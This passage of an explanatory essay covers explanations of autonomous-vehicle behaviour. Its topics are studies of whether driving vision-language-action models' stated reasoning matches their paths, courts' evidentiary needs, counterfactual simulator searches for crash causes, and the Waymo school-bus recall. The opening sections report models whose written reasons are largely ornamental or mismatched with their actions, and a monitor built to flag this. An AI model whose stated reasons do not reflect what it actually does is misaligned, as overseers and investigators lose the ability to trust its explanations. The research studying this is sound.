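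A larger experiment found much the same split. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, let four models write their reasoning for a scene, altered the text, fed it back and measured how far the path moved. In one kind of edit, a language model rewrote the decision, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Since any change of wording can move the path a little, the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. Separately, they checked whether the unaltered path ended on the side that the text had named. On Nvidia's set of real driving scenes, the results were:

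| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Average shift after rewriting the decision | Average shift with cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's text matched its path nearly nine times in ten, but rewriting the decision in the text hardly moved the path. Deleting the text moved the path more than twice as far, so having some text seems to affect this model's path more than the content of the text does. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more strongly to changes of meaning, but its path moved only about a fifth as far as it did when the cameras were removed. The fourth model, ORION, which the researchers tested on other scenes, responded no more to a rewritten decision than to a paraphrase.

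The paths of the two Alpamayo models matched their stated direction about as often as a coin toss would. That figure probably understates their consistency, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car's initial heading. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows how a bend in the road can mislead such a test. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the original heading, but within its lane the car had moved left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Small nudges are easier to misread in this way than full turns at junctions, which may explain part of AutoVLA's better score.

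Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by having people compare text and path with the road in view. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from real drives. The text was unreliable in 50 pairs, usually because it described something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle directly ahead that was really in the next lane. Texts about keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but texts about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The path matched 74 of the 100 reliable texts, so in about half of all pairs the text was both reliable and a correct description of what the car was about to do. The researchers picked scenes for variety, so the share on ordinary roads may differ, and one person did most of the labelling.

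A mismatch between text and path was also a warning sign. When the text was reliable, 7 of the 26 paths that departed from it were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. Yu and colleagues built an automatic monitor that compares the path with both the text and the lane. Its best version found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. A car could store the monitor's result with each sentence, so that an investigator would at least know when not to rely on the words. The monitor cannot catch an unsafe path that matches the text.

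Researchers disagree about how much Alpamayo's text influences its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory instructions for the same scene, such as to brake hard, turn or accelerate, and got nearly identical paths as long as the model had either its images or its motion history. It calls the reasoning "ornamental". That conflicts with VLADriveBench and the shifts Manalu and colleagues measured. Some of the difference may be due to method. Manalu and colleagues edited sentences the model had written itself, and a wholly foreign instruction may have less effect. In both sets of results, the camera images affect the path far more than the text does.

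*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensors of Alpamayo-R1 in eight ways across 1,996 clips and found that the path shifted 5.3 times as far when the stated reason changed as when it stayed the same. This seems to suggest that the path depends on the stated reason, but it is only a correlation, because a disturbance bad enough to change the reason is likely to change the path as well. A change in the stated reason may still be a useful warning that the path has shifted, even if it does not cause the shift.

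Training might make a model's actions match its stated reasons more closely. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia trained the original model in stages, and the last stage was meant to strengthen its reasoning and align its outputs. Yu and colleagues add that this stage included rewards for agreement between reasoning and action. Manalu and colleagues tested the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which had not gone through reward-based training, and Alpamayo 1.5, which had. Alpamayo 1.5 was more sensitive to the meaning of its text, but no better at ending up on the side it had named.

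Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, whose team includes an Nvidia researcher, compared Alpamayo models before and after such training on 200 samples. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a driving model with a critic that checks each link in a chain, from the observation o through a description of the scene z₁, a justification z₂ and a chosen manoeuvre z₃ to the path a. Each check R is 1 if the two items are consistent and 0 if they are not, and the overall score is the product:

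F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

A single broken link makes the score zero. But Foutter and colleagues point out that a perfect score does not prove faithfulness, because a model can write a consistent chain and still compute the path another way. Proof would require changing one link and checking that the later links and the path change to match. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right regardless of what its cameras show. This is also dangerous, because a mistake in the text would then directly affect the steering. A model that can fall back on its cameras may be safer, but its crashes may be harder to explain.

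### What a court needs from the explanation

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at Manchester, wrote *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest* with Buiten, a lawyer, and Schwammberger, another computer scientist. The paper considers what courts would want to know in cases like Molly's, starting from what a claimant has to prove. Molly's parents would first have to learn that software was driving. To win against the producer, they would then generally have to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect might be a failed sensor, or software that its designers had not prepared for the conditions on that road. A claim against a user requires a breach of duty instead, such as failing to watch the road.

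A stored reason is mainly evidence about causation. If the log records that the car kept its speed because no predicted path crossed its own, the parents can argue that a bad prediction caused the crash. To decide whether the prediction was bad enough to count as a defect, a court may want to know how often the whole fleet makes the same mistake, and no single car's log contains that information.

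Courts may also need evidence of what the system explained to its user before and during the drive, which Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations. Molly's car had nobody inside, but in the Key Largo case the parties argued over whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately.

Buiten and colleagues think a court can sometimes assign liability without knowing exactly what happened inside the software. It can ask whether the producer tested the car for the environment where it drove and marketed it responsibly. In their view, a producer should not escape liability by saying that the system is artificial intelligence and nobody knows why it acted. The producer should have to explain how it dealt with that unpredictability.

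The experiments on driving models would complicate a trial in which the car had written its own reasons. Suppose Molly's car had stored a sentence saying that the lane ahead was clear. Her parents would present it as evidence that the car had failed to detect her. The producer could cite the research and reply that the sentence had little to do with the path. The parents could make the same reply if the sentence favoured the producer. To settle the point, experts would have to test the exact version of the model that drove the car. Manalu and colleagues could run their tests because the developers had released the models. If the producer kept its model private, the court would have to order access.

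Buiten and colleagues also suggest that courts could consider the choice of design when deciding whether a product is defective. The claim would be stronger if the producer could reasonably have built a more explainable system. Molly's parents might argue that readable rules should have governed the brakes. The producer would presumably answer that its end-to-end model hits fewer people than a rule-based one would, and a court could ask for figures to support this.

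## Finding the cause of a simulated crash by rerunning it

Researchers could find out whether a driving model's words affected its path by changing something and running the model again. Investigators can do the same with a whole crash, even if the car stored no reasons for its actions. They rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the car's software drive through it, then remove some of the objects and rerun it to see whether the car still crashes.

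Two 2026 papers from researchers at King's College London and Rice University turn such reruns into a procedure with exact definitions. Elimelech and colleagues described the first version in June, and Tom Yaacov and three of the same researchers extended it in October in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. In both versions, the investigator has to run the actual steering software rather than a stand-in, but never looks inside it (black-box access).

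### Two arsonists and one fire

Under the usual legal test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The investigators in Rose's case relied on the same idea.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match would burn down the whole forest, so removing just one doesn't prevent the fire. The test therefore finds that neither arsonist caused it, which can't be right because nobody else did. In a variant where the forest burns only if both drop their matches, the test correctly identifies both arsonists as causes.

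Actual causality is the theory of what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the event would not have happened without it. The test fails when two arsonists each drop a match and either match alone would have started the fire, because removing one match would not have prevented it. Halpern and Pearl fix this by letting the person who applies the test change some other facts first. If the second arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was the second. Further rules restrict which facts one may change, since otherwise almost anything could count as a cause.

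In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) tightened those rules so that one may hold other facts fixed as they really were, but not change them. If either match alone is enough to start the fire, the cause is now the two matches together, and each match is only "part of a cause". If the fire needs both matches, each match is a cause by itself. The earlier definition did not distinguish these two cases.

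All of this depends on a model that someone has to build. Halpern and Pearl point out that a fire also needs oxygen, but oxygen cannot be identified as a cause if the model has no variable for it. They consider this a strength because it shifts the argument to which model is better. For a crash investigator, the choice of variables partly determines the answer before the first rerun.

### One switch for every obstacle

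In both papers, a neural network steers a car along a simulated track with obstacles. Its task is to reach the end without a collision, wherever the obstacles stand. The causal model of a crash has one yes/no variable for each obstacle (on the track or removed) and one for whether the same crash happens again. The simulator computes that outcome from the obstacles left on the track.

Finding a crash's cause by rerunning the simulation requires a rule for when two crashes count as the same. Elimelech and colleagues show a track with four obstacles. When they remove the second, the car still crashes, but in a different place, so the remaining obstacles explain a different crash from the one under investigation. Requiring exactly the same path would also fail, because the slightest change to the scene alters the path, and no smaller set of obstacles could reproduce the crash. As a compromise,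 they treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. Other kinds of system would need a different rule.

An explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensors had observed before the crash, since an obstacle round the next bend cannot have influenced the steering. The unseen obstacles stay in the simulation. If the investigator removes some of the observed obstacles, the car may get further and hit an unseen one, which shows that the remaining observed obstacles do not reproduce the original crash.

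Elimelech and colleagues treat the track's width and curves as constants in their model, partly because obstacle positions only make sense relative to the track, and partly because a crash on another track would arguably be a different failure. The second reason seems weaker. If the car would have got through on a gentler bend, a road engineer would want to know, but couldn't find this out from the model.

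### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Let N be the set of all obstacles in the scene, and let C(S) = 1 if the same crash happens when only the obstacles in S are on the track, and 0 if it does not. In this simplified notation, the two kinds of explanation are:

- A set S is a **sufficient explanation** if C(S) = 1 and C(T) = 0 for every smaller set T contained in S. It is a minimal set that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.
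- A set R is a **necessary explanation** if C(N ∖ R) = 0 and C(N ∖ T) = 1 for every smaller set T contained in R, where N ∖ R is the scene without the obstacles in R. It is a minimal set whose removal changes the outcome.

The June paper had only the first definition, and Yaacov and colleagues added the second. In the example they use to compare the two, the car hits obstacle 6:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? | What follows |
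|---|---|---|
| All of them | Yes | This is the original scene |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes | 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes | 1, 5 and 6 are another |
| All except 3 | Yes | Removing 3 alone does not help |
| All except 1 and 3 | No | 1 and 3 are a necessary explanation |
| Only 1 and 3 | No | 1 and 3 are not sufficient |
| All except 6 | No | True, but uninteresting, since 6 is what the car hit |

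Obstacles 1 and 3 are like the two arsonists. As long as 5 and 6 are in place, either 1 or 3 is enough to cause the crash, so it still happens if only one of those two is removed. An engineer can reproduce the crash in a test with three obstacles, but preventing it requires dealing with both 1 and 3. An engineer who had only the first sufficient explanation would not have known about obstacle 1.

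A crash can have several necessary explanations. Obstacle 6 is one by itself, as the last row shows. Finding the others requires running the simulation, because an extra obstacle can push a car onto a safer path, so nobody can deduce the necessary explanations from the sufficient ones. Removing obstacle 5, for example, would also prevent the crash if the two sufficient explanations in the table were the only ones and adding obstacles could never help the car. Each necessary explanation gives one way of avoiding the crash, which may not be the easiest or the only one.

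An obstacle's **degree of responsibility** is 1/|R|, where |R| is the number of obstacles in the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. If no necessary explanation contains it, the degree is 0. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a degree of 1/2, and obstacle 6 has a degree of 1.

The measure comes from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, which illustrates it with elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, six voters would have to switch sides to reverse the result, so each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, one switch would be enough, so each of the six has a degree of 1. The paper distinguishes this measure from moral responsibility, and it defines blame separately because blame depends on what a person knew, or should have known, when acting. A degree of 1/2 for an obstacle therefore has no bearing on who should pay for the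 crash.

We cannot tell from the model which of obstacles 1 and 3 actually sent the car towards obstacle 6. Halpern discusses a well-known example with the same problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't. If the model contains only the two throws, this case looks the same as that of the two arsonists. To identify Suzy's throw as the cause, we have to add variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

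Similarly, obstacle 1 may have deflected the car, while obstacle 3 would have done so only if obstacle 1 had not been there. The car's recorded path and steering might show this, but the yes/no variables do not. Elimelech and colleagues accept that a model which followed the order of events would be more accurate, but say it would need much more computation to produce explanations.

### The search for a necessary explanation

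A scene with 18 removable obstacles offers 262,143 different sets to remove. An exhaustive search tries single obstacles first, then pairs, then threes, and stops at the first set that changes the outcome. That can still take thousands of runs. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search by first estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility:

1. The program simulates the original scene and lists the removable obstacles that the car observed.
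2. It picks a number of random sets of these obstacles (50 in the main tests) and reruns the scene without each set.
3. It keeps the sets whose removal changed the outcome, and drops any set that contains another one on the list.
4. It gives each obstacle a score of one divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it, or 0 if none does.
5. It removes the obstacle with the highest score, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until the outcome changes.
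6. It tries the smaller sets within that group, to find out whether some of the removals were superfluous.

Suppose that in the example above, the random sets whose removal prevents the crash are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. The program drops the second because it contains the first. Obstacles 1, 2 and 3 each score 1/3, which is too low for 1 and 3 and too high for 2. In step 5 the program removes obstacle 1, then 1 and 2, then all three, at which point the crash disappears. In step 6 it finds that removing 1 and 3 is enough. The wrong estimates only added a few runs.

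Bad estimates cannot make the answer wrong, because the program checks every candidate in the simulator. In the worst case, it removes everything and then must try a great many smaller sets. The guarantee assumes that removing everything removable prevents the crash, which would be false if one obstacle had to stay on the car's track and the car would hit it even with the rest gone. The answer is minimal only within the group from step 5, so a smaller necessary explanation may exist elsewhere in the scene.

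To find sufficient explanations, the June version starts with an empty track and adds the highest-scoring obstacles until the original crash reappears.

### How much the estimates saved

Elimelech and colleagues tested their version on 32 crashes on one track, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 obstacles. With 6 obstacles, exhaustive search was quicker, taking a median of 64 runs compared with at least 137 for the guided search with its final trimming step. The guided search did better in larger scenes. With 15 obstacles, it took 399 runs when it used 200 random sets for its estimates, compared with 1,152 for exhaustive search. With only 100 random sets, it took 1,261 runs, more than exhaustive search, because the poor ranking left a large group to trim. Skipping the trimming made the guided search very fast but produced explanations of about 7 to 10 obstacles where 3 were enough.

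Yaacov and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 15 tracks across two driving simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive. Each track had 100 crashes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19. To rule out easy answers, they did not let the search remove the obstacle the car had hit, and they used only scenes in which the car had observed every obstacle.

The guided search needed fewer runs than the exhaustive one in all 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, but the reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the number of runs fell from 447 to 97. On MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324, hardly enough to justify the extra programming. The reductions were generally smaller in MetaDrive, which matters because MetaDrive is closer to real driving than LiteRacer, though neither is very close.

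### Looking for a nearby scene without the crash

Besides knowing which obstacles to remove, an engineer may want a complete counterfactual scene, as close as possible to the original, in which the crash does not happen. To find one, Yaacov and colleagues use a third of their simulation runs to identify necessary explanations. In the rest, they randomly shift only the obstacles in those explanations and keep the closest scene that avoids the crash. They compared this method with random search, which can shift any obstacle, and with a method called DeCaF.

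*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a debugging method for simulated control systems such as gearboxes and cruise control. DeCaF collects simulated runs that pass and fail, and trains a model to predict which inputs will pass. It then looks for a passing input close to the failing one, checks it in the simulator, and summarizes the changes as a rule that an engineer can read.

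In one example, an automatic gearbox fails a test because the engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within ten seconds. The failing run lasts 50 seconds and has seven throttle settings and three brake settings. DeCaF changes two throttle settings and one brake setting. Its rule is to keep the throttle at or below 54.5 for about the first seven seconds and at or below 59.3 from about 36 to 42 seconds, and to keep the brake at or above 212.3 from about 17 to 33 seconds.

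The new input passes, but the rule includes unnecessary changes. If the limit applies to the first ten seconds, as the description suggests, nothing the driver does at 17 or 36 seconds can affect the result, so only the first of the three changes can have mattered. Yaacov and colleagues object to counterfactual methods because a nearby scene that passes can differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the failure. Ghazal and colleagues check for this problem by undoing the changes to one input at a time and rerunning the simulation. Even in the variant of DeCaF that did best on this check, about one in nine successful counterfactuals contained unnecessary changes.

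On their own three systems, their most successful variant repaired an average of 82 per cent of the failures, with 93 per cent on two of the systems and 59 per cent on a line of five cars following one another. Yaacov and colleagues used this variant. The following results are for 19 obstacles, with 20 crashes per track. Each group of three figures gives the method based on necessary explanations first, then DeCaF, then random search:

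| Track | Crashes avoided with 100 runs | Average distance from the original scene with 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, curved | 18 / 14 / 16 | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.36 |
| MetaDrive, straight | 14 / 5 / 6 | 0.21 / 0.39 / 0.42 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 16 / 9 / 10 | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.29 |
| LiteRacer, long and narrow with lane shifts | 20 / 16 / 20 | 0.34 / 0.50 / 1.14 |
| LiteRacer, short and narrow with a wavy course | 20 / 20 / 20 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 1.03 |

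In LiteRacer, necessary explanations and random search both avoided every crash, but random search had to alter the scene two or three times as much. In MetaDrive, the new method also succeeded more often, by a wide margin on the straight track. But on the curved track with 18 obstacles and 300 runs, random search avoided 18 of 20 crashes and the new method avoided 17. On the long, narrow lane-shift track with 15 obstacles, DeCaF's scenes were closer to the original, at a distance of 0.39 compared with 0.49.

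DeCaF's poor results call for some caution. To collect its training examples, Ghazal and colleagues ran up to 50 searches of up to 300 simulations for each requirement, or as many as 15,000 simulations. In this comparison, it had between 100 and 400. It also had to handle the positions of up to 19 obstacles, although it was designed for a handful of input signals. The comparison shows that necessary explanations are a good way to use a few hundred simulations of this kind of scene, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare on a gearbox.

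The measure of success is also weaker than the stated aim. Yaacov and colleagues describe the aim as a scene in which the car passes, but they score a method on whether it avoids the original crash. A car that misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 9 would therefore seem to count as a success, even though an investigator who recommended that change would be replacing one crash with another.

### When the same scene gives different results

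Both papers assume that only the scene can change the car's path. If so, one run per scene is enough, because a second would give the same result. In many simulators, however, results vary between runs of the same scene. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2026) repeated one simulation 30 times with identical settings and no sensor noise, and the results still varied. One reason was that the simulator's parts ran in parallel and their calculation times varied. Another was that the car's controller used a calculation method that does not always return the same answer.

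How often rerunning a test gives a different result depends on the simulator and the software under test. Amini, Naseri and Nejati repeated tests of several driving set-ups in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). Between 4 and 68 per cent of the tests were unstable by one measure, and up to 74 per cent by a stricter one in some set-ups, as cited in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026).

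Such instability would distort the search for necessary explanations from the start. Suppose the original scene leads to the crash in only 80 per cent of runs, and the program's 50 random removals have no effect. About ten of those runs would avoid the crash by chance. The program would wrongly count ten irrelevant sets of obstacles as ways of preventing the crash and base its ranking on them. It might then stop at the first removal tested in a run that avoided the crash by chance.

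The remedy is to run every scene many times and compare how often the crash occurs. Valle and colleagues apply this to delta debugging, an older technique that shortens a failing test by removing pieces and checking whether the failure persists. Delta debugging resembles the search for a sufficient explanation, but its guarantee is weaker. It ensures that no single remaining piece can be removed without losing the failure, though it might still be possible to remove two together. Valle and colleagues ran tests up to 30 times each, sorted the failures into types, and accepted a shorter test only if it produced the same type of failure about as often as the original. They tried this on software that dispatches lifts, a small wheeled robot, and a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model.

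The method used to sort failures into types can change the result. Using one common statistical method, Valle and colleagues divided the wheeled robot's failures into three types based on positions that differed by about 5 centimetres, a negligible distance for this robot. A second method correctly found one type. For crashes into obstacles, the rule that the car must hit the same obstacle avoids this problem, but many real failures have no such marker.

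The shorter tests also reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, and for the lifts this held in every scenario. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing events that added random variation but didn't contribute to the failure. An investigator whose simulated crash doesn't recur on every rerun could therefore look for a sufficient explanation first, then run further experiments on that simpler scene. The higher failure rate would not be an estimate of how likely the real accident was, though, because that accident happened with all the other events included. Reproducing a failure is even harder with AI agents, which may act differently each time they get the same task.

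Repetition takes a lot of computing time. Four hundred runs took roughly 7 to 15 minutes in MetaDrive, but *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) used CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, and its scenarios took an average of about 13 minutes each. At that rate, 400 runs one after another would take three and a half days, and repeating each 30 times would take more than three months. A real reconstruction would take less time because it would cover only the last seconds before a crash, and an investigator could use several computers. Even so, Valle and colleagues gave up on 50 repetitions because shortening a single test could take more than a day.

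### The real road and the simulated one

Running a simulation twice can expose an unstable simulator, but not one that gives the same wrong result each time. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping software drove the same road in three simulators, failing in two and passing in the third. An investigator with only one simulator would have no sign that the result depended on the choice of simulator.

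Yaacov and colleagues used two simulators, which is good evidence that the search works in different software. But they used no physical car, so their results don't show whether either simulator would give the right answer about a car on a road. Before removing anything from the scene, an investigator can rerun it unchanged and compare the simulated path with the recorded one. If the paths differ, there is no point in continuing. If they agree, the simulator is right about the one recorded case, but its results for the altered scenes still have to be taken on trust.

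The check requires a record of everything that could have influenced the steering, and Uber's log might have been detailed enough. Where the record is incomplete, investigators can try several versions of the scene, as Volvo's engineers did with Herzberg's walk. In some simulators, even the simulated scene is uncertain. CARLA, for example, does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed.

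Traffic also differs from a track with obstacles because the other vehicles react. In the causal model, each obstacle is independent, so removing one leaves the rest where they were. But if a van that braked suddenly had not been there, the car behind it would have driven differently. To predict how, the investigator needs a model of that car's driver, and any error in that model becomes an error in the explanation.

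### From obstacles to faults

Even a perfect rerun would identify only features of the scene. In Tempe, the obvious necessary explanation is Herzberg's presence. This is true but doesn't help engineers, just as it doesn't help them to learn that a car would not have hit obstacle 6 if obstacle 6 had not been there. They could act on the finding that the software discarded her past positions whenever it changed her label. Investigators learned this from Uber's logs and design rules, and a rerun could not have revealed it by identifying a set of obstacles.

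Explanations in terms of obstacles can still help engineers find a fault. If most necessary explanations for one car were pairs of obstacles on opposite sides of a bend, its developers would have a good idea of which situations to study or add to the training. But finding such a pattern takes many crashes, which a developer can produce in a simulator and an accident investigator is unlikely to have.

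The definitions would also allow yes/no variables to stand for design decisions as well as obstacles, though neither paper tries this. For Tempe, separate variables could represent discarding past positions, the one-second delay, the limit on braking and switching off the factory brakes. A necessary explanation would then be a minimal set of design changes that would have prevented the crash. Uber could likewise have switched on the changes in its later software separately and in groups to find out which mattered.

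The investigator would lose the method's main convenience by doing this. Someone would have to build versions of the software in which each decision can be reversed without affecting the others, and normally only the manufacturer can do that. Some changes cannot be reversed separately. For example, if the developer has retrained a neural network, there is no single setting to switch back.

As long as the variables are obstacles, people may misread the result. A manufacturer could tell a court that obstacles 1 and 3 caused the crash, which would fairly describe a necessary explanation under these definitions. But the software was supposed to get past the obstacles wherever they stood. Moving 1 and 3 gets the car through this scene but leaves the software just as likely to fail in the next one.

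## Waymo, the Austin school buses and causes outside the driving software

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. The driving software had stopped for the bus, but it drove on after a person in Michigan wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Rerunning the software by itself would therefore not have explained why the car passed the bus.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When a car's software is uncertain about something, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who gives information or advice but does not drive. The NTSB describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up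 children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The empty Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo sent a question to an agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the agent replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

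Without a record of the question and the reply, the incident would look like a plain software failure in which the car stopped, waited and left too early. The exchange shows that the software had identified the right possibility and then received false information. The explanation therefore also has to cover what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, and what training and instructions Waymo had given. The NTSB has not yet reported on any of these. Cars in the lane between the Waymo and the bus could have briefly blocked the camera's view, or the agent may have had a clear picture and misread it.

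The exchange doesn't rule out the software as a cause, though. The software needed help to recognise flashing lights and two extended stop arms in good weather, and Waymo had designed it so that one word from an agent could let the car proceed. If the agent had said "Yes", the car would presumably have waited. It would also have waited if Waymo had programmed it never to move while a stop arm was visible to its cameras. Both the agent's reply and Waymo's design rule are therefore causes under the but-for test.

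### What the bus filmed and what Waymo logged

Austin's school buses carry several outside cameras, including some on the stop arms that film vehicles failing to stop. The NTSB relied on video to establish how the cars moved, and mentions the bus cameras in discussing that evidence. The wording of the question and the reply must have come from Waymo, although the report gives no source for it. Neither record would have been enough on its own, because the bus cameras could not record a message to Michigan, and without the cameras the district might never have known that a car had passed.

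The families in the Key Largo case had no such independent record for years. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses have these cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to witness a violation. The number of known incidents in a city therefore depends partly on how many of its buses carry cameras.

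The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had already asked Waymo for the kind of evidence that bus cameras cannot supply. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA asked for video of each incident and of any remote assistance, renderings of the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, and a brief explanation of each decision. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the answers were due by 20 January, eight days after the incident on East Oltorf Street.

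### The defect that Waymo repaired

Federal interest began with a video from Atlanta, where on 22 September 2025 a Waymo stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought other such incidents had very likely occurred.

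Waymo gave its explanation on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer reports a safety defect. The software includes features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as buses. According to Waymo, these features caused no trouble at school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on to clear the path.

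This is a good explanation of its kind. It identifies a mechanism, accounts for cars that stopped properly and then left early, and shows why the behaviour appeared when it did. It also offers an answer to Koopman's later question of whether the problem was old or new. If it was new, as Waymo says, the safety record of earlier software, which had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, was a poor guide to how the new release would behave around school buses.

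Waymo's engineers found the mechanism in October while looking into a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November they installed new software that no longer gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software by then, so the recall didn't change how they drove, but it put the defect and the remedy on the public record.

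The form links the defect to 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November. The Austin school district had documented 19 passings by about then. A passing may not lead to a citation, so the difference does not show that the passings had different causes, but it leaves that possibility open. The cause is also uncertain in Atlanta, where Education Week (2026) reported nine violations "since May 2025". If the first happened in May, a software release from August cannot have caused it.

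### Incidents after the fix

The Austin school district (Austin ISD) soon complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than they seem, because the rollout only began on 5 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

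The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Koopman. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, including ones on 12 and 14 January, eight weeks after the last car received the fix.

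On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy worked. NHTSA will also try to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

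Austin's first 23 incidents cannot account for that majority, because at most nine of them happened after 5 November. NHTSA must have counted others, from later in 2026, from other cities or from Waymo's own reports. News reports in November 2026 still gave the district's figure as 19, which was a year out of date.

It is also hard to judge the fix by the share of incidents that came after it without knowing how often the cars met school buses. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas the period from the fix to the recall query contains some 35 weeks of school. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period, the fix could have cut the weekly rate by two-thirds and most incidents would still have come afterwards. Austin's figures suggest an improvement. The district had reported an average of 1.5 violations a week in the autumn, and its count then rose by only four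 in two months, including holidays. NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate the rate of violations per encounter.

Waymo says that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company has promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomes a discussion of how recalls should work for constantly changing software. In a city that films every bus stop, several months without a citation would be real evidence of improvement, but it would be much weaker evidence elsewhere. Waymo also says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That may well be true, and Waymo could still have a specific weakness around school buses, where Koopman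 roughly estimates that its record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

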